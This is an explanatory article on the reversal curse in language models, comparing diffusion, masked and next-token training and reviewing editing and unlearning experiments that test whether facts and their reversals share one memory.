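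A next-token model can get similar practice from masked examples. Each example contains a copy of a sentence with some tokens hidden, followed by the complete sentence, and the model learns only from predicting the complete one. By the time it has to write "Daphne", it has already read the film title in the copy. The model still reads from left to right, and the test uses ordinary questions with no blanks.

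Masked diffusion models are trained to fill in hidden tokens, with the share hidden varying from almost none to almost all. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Two examples are LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, and Dream, with 7 billion.

### Why the position of the blank matters

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that practice at filling in blanks doesn't fully explain why diffusion models do better on reversed questions. Hiding the first word of "Power is Knowledge" trains a model to produce "Power" when "Knowledge" comes after the blank. In the reversed question, "Knowledge is ____", "Knowledge" comes before the blank, and the model never practised that arrangement.

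The analysis explains the transfer with a one-layer model. The support that "Knowledge" gives to the answer "Power" is a product of two numbers:

support = attention to "Knowledge" × stored association from "Knowledge" to "Power"

The position of the words affects the attention but not the stored association, which is a cell in a matrix. Suppose the association is 10, and the model gives "Knowledge" an attention of 0.6 when it comes after the blank and 0.3 when it comes before. The support, which is the association times the attention, is then 6 in the practised arrangement and 3 in the reversed one, which may still be enough.

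This works only if the stored association doesn't include position. In some older designs, the model adds a word's position to its vector, so "Knowledge" as the first word is a different cue from "Knowledge" as the third. The researchers tested three designs on pairs of letters that always came in the same order, with filler symbols around them. In sequences of ten tokens, the older design got 11.5% of reversed questions right. RoPE, the method that LLaDA and Dream use, got 43.1%, and ALiBi, which only adjusts attention for distance, got 99.8%. A next-token model of similar size got none right.

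The association from B to A carries over from one arrangement of the words to another. The association from A to B is stored in a separate cell, which the model learns when B is the hidden word. The analysis therefore explains how a model can learn both one-way links from a single sentence, but it doesn't suggest that they merge.

The researchers also fine-tuned large models on facts in one order, including facts from a collection called T-REx and facts about parents and children.

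| Model | Type | T-REx, trained order | T-REx, reverse | Parents and children, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 48.3% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Next-token | 87.3% | 2.8% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Next-token | 89.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Next-token | 100% | 0% | 3.0% |

The parents and children are real people, so the models may have already learned some of the answers. But the same is true of the next-token models, which mostly failed.

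Diffusion models can also fail to recall facts in reverse. *DiffER* trained LLaDA, a diffusion model, on sentences such as "A's parent is B" and on answering "B" when asked for A's parent. LLaDA then got 92% of those questions right, but only 47% for "Who is B's child?" and 25% for "Whose parent is B?". It also got only 24% for "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as the trained question, so much of the loss came from the wording. For companies and their chief executives, the loss clearly came from the direction, because rewording the forward question lowered the score only from 84% to 78%, while both reversed questions scored below 1%.

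In that experiment, LLaDA went through the questions and answers 50 times with only the answer hidden, so this stage gave no practice at producing A. That may have favoured the forward direction, though it doesn't explain why companies did so much worse than parents. Hiding only part of a name was a smaller problem. LLaDA sometimes garbled names, as in "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn, but hiding each name either entirely or not at all raised the 47% to just 49%.

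### Three training methods on four tests

Coda-Forno and colleagues compared next-token training, masked training and masked examples on four tests. For each test, they trained models on some facts in both orders, to teach the models that facts could be reversed, and on other facts in only one order. The table shows how often the models produced the missing reversals on three of the tests.

| Test | Material | Masked model | Next-token model with masked examples |
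|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reversal | Three-token facts about 1,000 abstract entities | 100% | 99.5% |
| Nonsense words | Comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | Invented names and descriptions | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Models trained only on next-token prediction scored near zero. Training with blanks also helped on the fourth test, a hierarchy of made-up categories. The masked models look better than the next-token models trained with masked examples, but the comparison is not fair outside the simple test. For the nonsense words and celebrities, the masked model was a version of BERT with 340 million parameters and the next-token model was Gemma 3 with 4 billion, and the two also differed in design and earlier training.

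All six scores in the table fell to 0% without practice at producing A. On the simple test, hiding A some of the time was nearly enough for the next-token model with masked examples to succeed. The masked model succeeded reliably only when training hid both A and B. This difference has no obvious explanation.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also tried training a masked model without ever hiding B. The model saw B in every example, but only as a cue for predicting A, and it could not complete the forward sentence "A > ____" at all. Many developers train chatbots to predict only the answers in a conversation, so the researchers suggest that chatbots may not reliably learn to produce what appears only in the questions.

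The models also took into account the relation between the two names, rather than learning only that they go together. After learning that femp are more dangerous than glon, they never completed "glon are more dangerous than ____" with "femp". An autoassociative matrix that stored only the two words would return "femp" for the cue "glon" whatever the question.

### Comparing activity inside the models

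To test whether a fact and its reversal share an entry in memory, Coda-Forno and colleagues recorded activity in the models' feed-forward blocks, parts of each layer that seem to work somewhat like a lookup table. They made each recording at the point where the model had to supply the missing name. They compared recordings by cosine distance, which is 0 when two patterns point in the same direction and 1 when they are orthogonal. Averaged over 20 facts, the pattern for a fact was far from the pattern for its reversal.

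Patterns that are far apart can still be related in a regular way. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" gives about the same result as subtracting "woman" from "queen". Coda-Forno and colleagues therefore subtracted the pattern for each reversal from the pattern for the original fact. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell these differences from the differences between pairs of different facts. With masked examples, the probe did no better than guessing when the other fact was unrelated. In the masked model, it had the most trouble when the other fact was about the same source entity.

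Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models store the two directions as separate entries. That is plausible, but their measurements could easily miss a shared memory because they record activity rather than weights. Such recordings would reveal a memory with one entry per fact that became active whichever name was the cue, but they might miss one that worked like the symmetric matrix that stores stork–baby. That matrix uses the same weights in both directions, yet the cues "stork" and "baby" are orthogonal, and so are the answers they retrieve.

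Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that the probe also cannot rule out a nonlinear rule connecting each fact to its reversal. A study of invented families shows that a search for regular differences can miss even a fairly simple rule.

### Signs of a shared memory

Kim and colleagues trained 27 small next-token models from scratch on facts about 1,000 families. For half the families, the text left out who was whose father or mother, which a model could work out from who was whose son or daughter. All the models learned the text perfectly. With a weight decay below 1, none reliably filled in the missing parents. At higher values, some were almost always right and others still failed, even among models that differed only in their random starting point.

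In the middle layers of a successful model, each relation worked like a matrix. Let *s* be the vector for Alice, *o* the vector for Bob, and *M* the matrix for "husband". Then *s*′*Mo* is close to 1 if Bob is Alice's husband and close to 0 if he isn't. Swapping the rows and columns of *M* gives *M*′, and *o*′*M*′*s* always equals *s*′*Mo*. So a single matrix can represent "husband" in one direction and "wife" in the other.

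These matrices picked out the right relative more than 95% of the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time, and the swapped "husband" matrix also worked for "wife". Kim and colleagues found no such structure in a model that couldn't reverse facts. They found a constant difference between the vectors for two relatives only for husbands and wives, so a probe looking for constant differences could have missed most of the connection between the two directions.

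Wang and Sun suspect that ordinary models may represent Bob differently as a cue and as an answer, and they tried to design a model that avoids this inconsistency. It follows the joint-embedding predictive architecture that the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. One part of the model turns each name into a single vector. Another part uses the vectors for the cue and the relation to predict the answer's vector instead of its tokens. Training moves the prediction toward the right person's vector and away from those of other people in the same batch. The model therefore represents Bob as an answer with the same vector it forms when it reads "Bob".

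Unlike the standard models, this model could reverse facts about people with two-token names, but it did worse as Wang and Sun added layers. Deeper models scored near zero when 20 people shared each part of a name. Widening the layers helped slightly. A memory layer, which is a very wide layer in which only a few units respond to each name, helped far more. It had about as many weights as the widened layers it replaced (61.4 million against 61.1 million), so the improvement probably came from keeping similar names apart.

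The ability to reverse facts also let the model build on what it had stored. If X is 5, Y is 3 and X plus Y equals Z, it can learn that Z is 8 and use Z in the next sum. On problems with up to about 6,500 facts, it beat two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Both had the facts in their context, though much stronger reasoning models exist now.

Wang and Sun had to specify where in the model each person's vector would form. The memory layer is also built on the assumption that every name belongs to a different person, which would make it harder for the model to learn that Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens are the same man. Even with a shared vector for Bob, the model could still store "Alice's husband" and "Bob's wife" as separate memories.

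Still, success in these two studies is stronger evidence of a shared memory than the success of masked models. The test facts appeared in only one direction, so whatever the models knew in the other direction had to come from what they learned in the first. A masked model practices both directions directly, so its high scores in both could come from two separate links, as could people's equal recall.

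### A successive test for language models

Kahana's successive tests would have the same main weakness with a language model, because facts that are common in the training text would be easier to recall in both directions. But researchers can change one direction of a fact in a model and see what happens to the other. They can also test the model repeatedly without changing its weights, whereas people learn from the first test.

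A suitable experiment would have four steps:

1. Train a model until it answers a set of facts in both directions.
2. Make a copy, and strengthen or damage the forward direction of half the facts.
3. For each fact, test the reversed question and a reworded forward question.
4. Test the untouched facts in the same way.

If the two directions share a memory, the answer to the reversed question should change about as much as the answer to the reworded forward one. If they have separate memories, it should change no more than the answers to questions about the untouched facts.

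Researchers have already tried parts of this. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* reports what happened when researchers edited only the forward direction in LLaDA and Dream. Both models gave the new answer about 95% of the time when the question matched the edit. When the question was reworded, LLaDA gave it 73% of the time and Dream 88%. Accuracy on reversed questions barely changed, going from 22.4% to 22.5% in LLaDA and from 20.3% to 20.1% in Dream. When the researchers also edited the reverse direction, accuracy on reversed questions rose to 42% in LLaDA and 73% in Dream.

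The editing method could produce this result by itself, so the result isn't clear evidence of two memories. The method adds an outer product of the new answer and the cue to a weight matrix, which is the one-way *ba*′ of the simplest matrix memory. Such an edit could be one-way even in a model whose original knowledge was two-way.

Kim and colleagues used a method that is less open to this objection. They trained a model briefly on one new fact, for instance that Alice's husband was now Ben instead of Bob, and repeated this for 50 facts. Almost all of the edits worked, whether or not the model could reverse facts. Related facts usually changed to match in a model that could reverse facts, but almost never in one that couldn't. For instance, Ben's wife would now be Alice, and Ben would be the father of her children. The method was the same, so the difference must come from how the models had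 stored the families. Across models, the accuracy of the relation matrices accounted for about 94% of the variation in how well the changes spread.

#### Damaging one direction

Unlearning trains a model to forget particular knowledge, so it can test whether damaging recall in one direction also damages it in the other. In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) trained Llama 3 8B to forget facts from the Wikidata database using only forward questions, and scored forgetting from 0 to 1. One common method, NPO, lowers the probability of the right answer compared with the original model. It raised the forgetting score from 0.07 to 0.64 on the forward questions and from 0.11 to 0.60 on reworded ones, but only from 0.10 to 0.21 on reversed ones. By this measure, only a small part of the forgetting carried over to the reversed questions.

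The effect of Dahal and colleagues' own method, NEDS, carried over to the reverse direction much more, with scores of 1.00 forward and 0.73 in reverse. NEDS did little harm to other facts about the same subjects. But it also raised the score to 1.00 on questions that needed several linked facts, so it may have disrupted everything close to the target.

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) made a smaller Llama model forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. The direct question was how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and the reversed question was which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. The table shows what the model could still recall after training on an older set of questions.

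| Method | Direct questions | Reversed questions | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% | 44% |
| RMU, which scrambles activity related to the topic | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 16% |
| GradDiff, which trains directly against the right answers | 0% | 8% | 0% |

RMU and NPO seem to leave the backward link intact, but these reversed questions are easy. The answer is always the Challenger disaster, so a model could often guess it without remembering the particular fact. RMU may also have blocked whatever followed the name "Challenger" without erasing the facts, since the model failed other questions about the shuttle too and could answer only those that didn't name it. GradDiff did impair the model's answers to the reversed questions, but it also lowered its score on general knowledge from 86% to 64%.

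When Peleg and colleagues used both direct and reversed questions to train a model to forget, NPO reduced what it knew in reverse to 0%, but RMU left 96%. For most methods, then, training in both directions makes forgetting in both directions more reliable, just as it does for learning.

Shared parts are weaker evidence of one two-way memory than a shared change. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) compared the parts of a model that recall a fact with those that recall its reversal. For facts linking superheroes and people, about 70% of the parts were the same. But the same parts can hold separate memories, just as a single matrix holds both stork–baby and lamp–river.

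All of these figures are averages, so they can't show whether the two directions change together for each fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues' simple test would suit this question because the small masked model answers every missing reversal and researchers know exactly what it was trained on. Researchers could retrain a copy on false forward facts, such as "A > C" in place of "A > B", hiding only C so that the backward direction isn't trained. They would then test the copy on "B < ____". If it still answers A as often as before, the two directions are separate. If it stops for some facts but not others, researchers could count the facts that changed in both directions, in one or in neither, and calculate Yule's Q as Kahana did.
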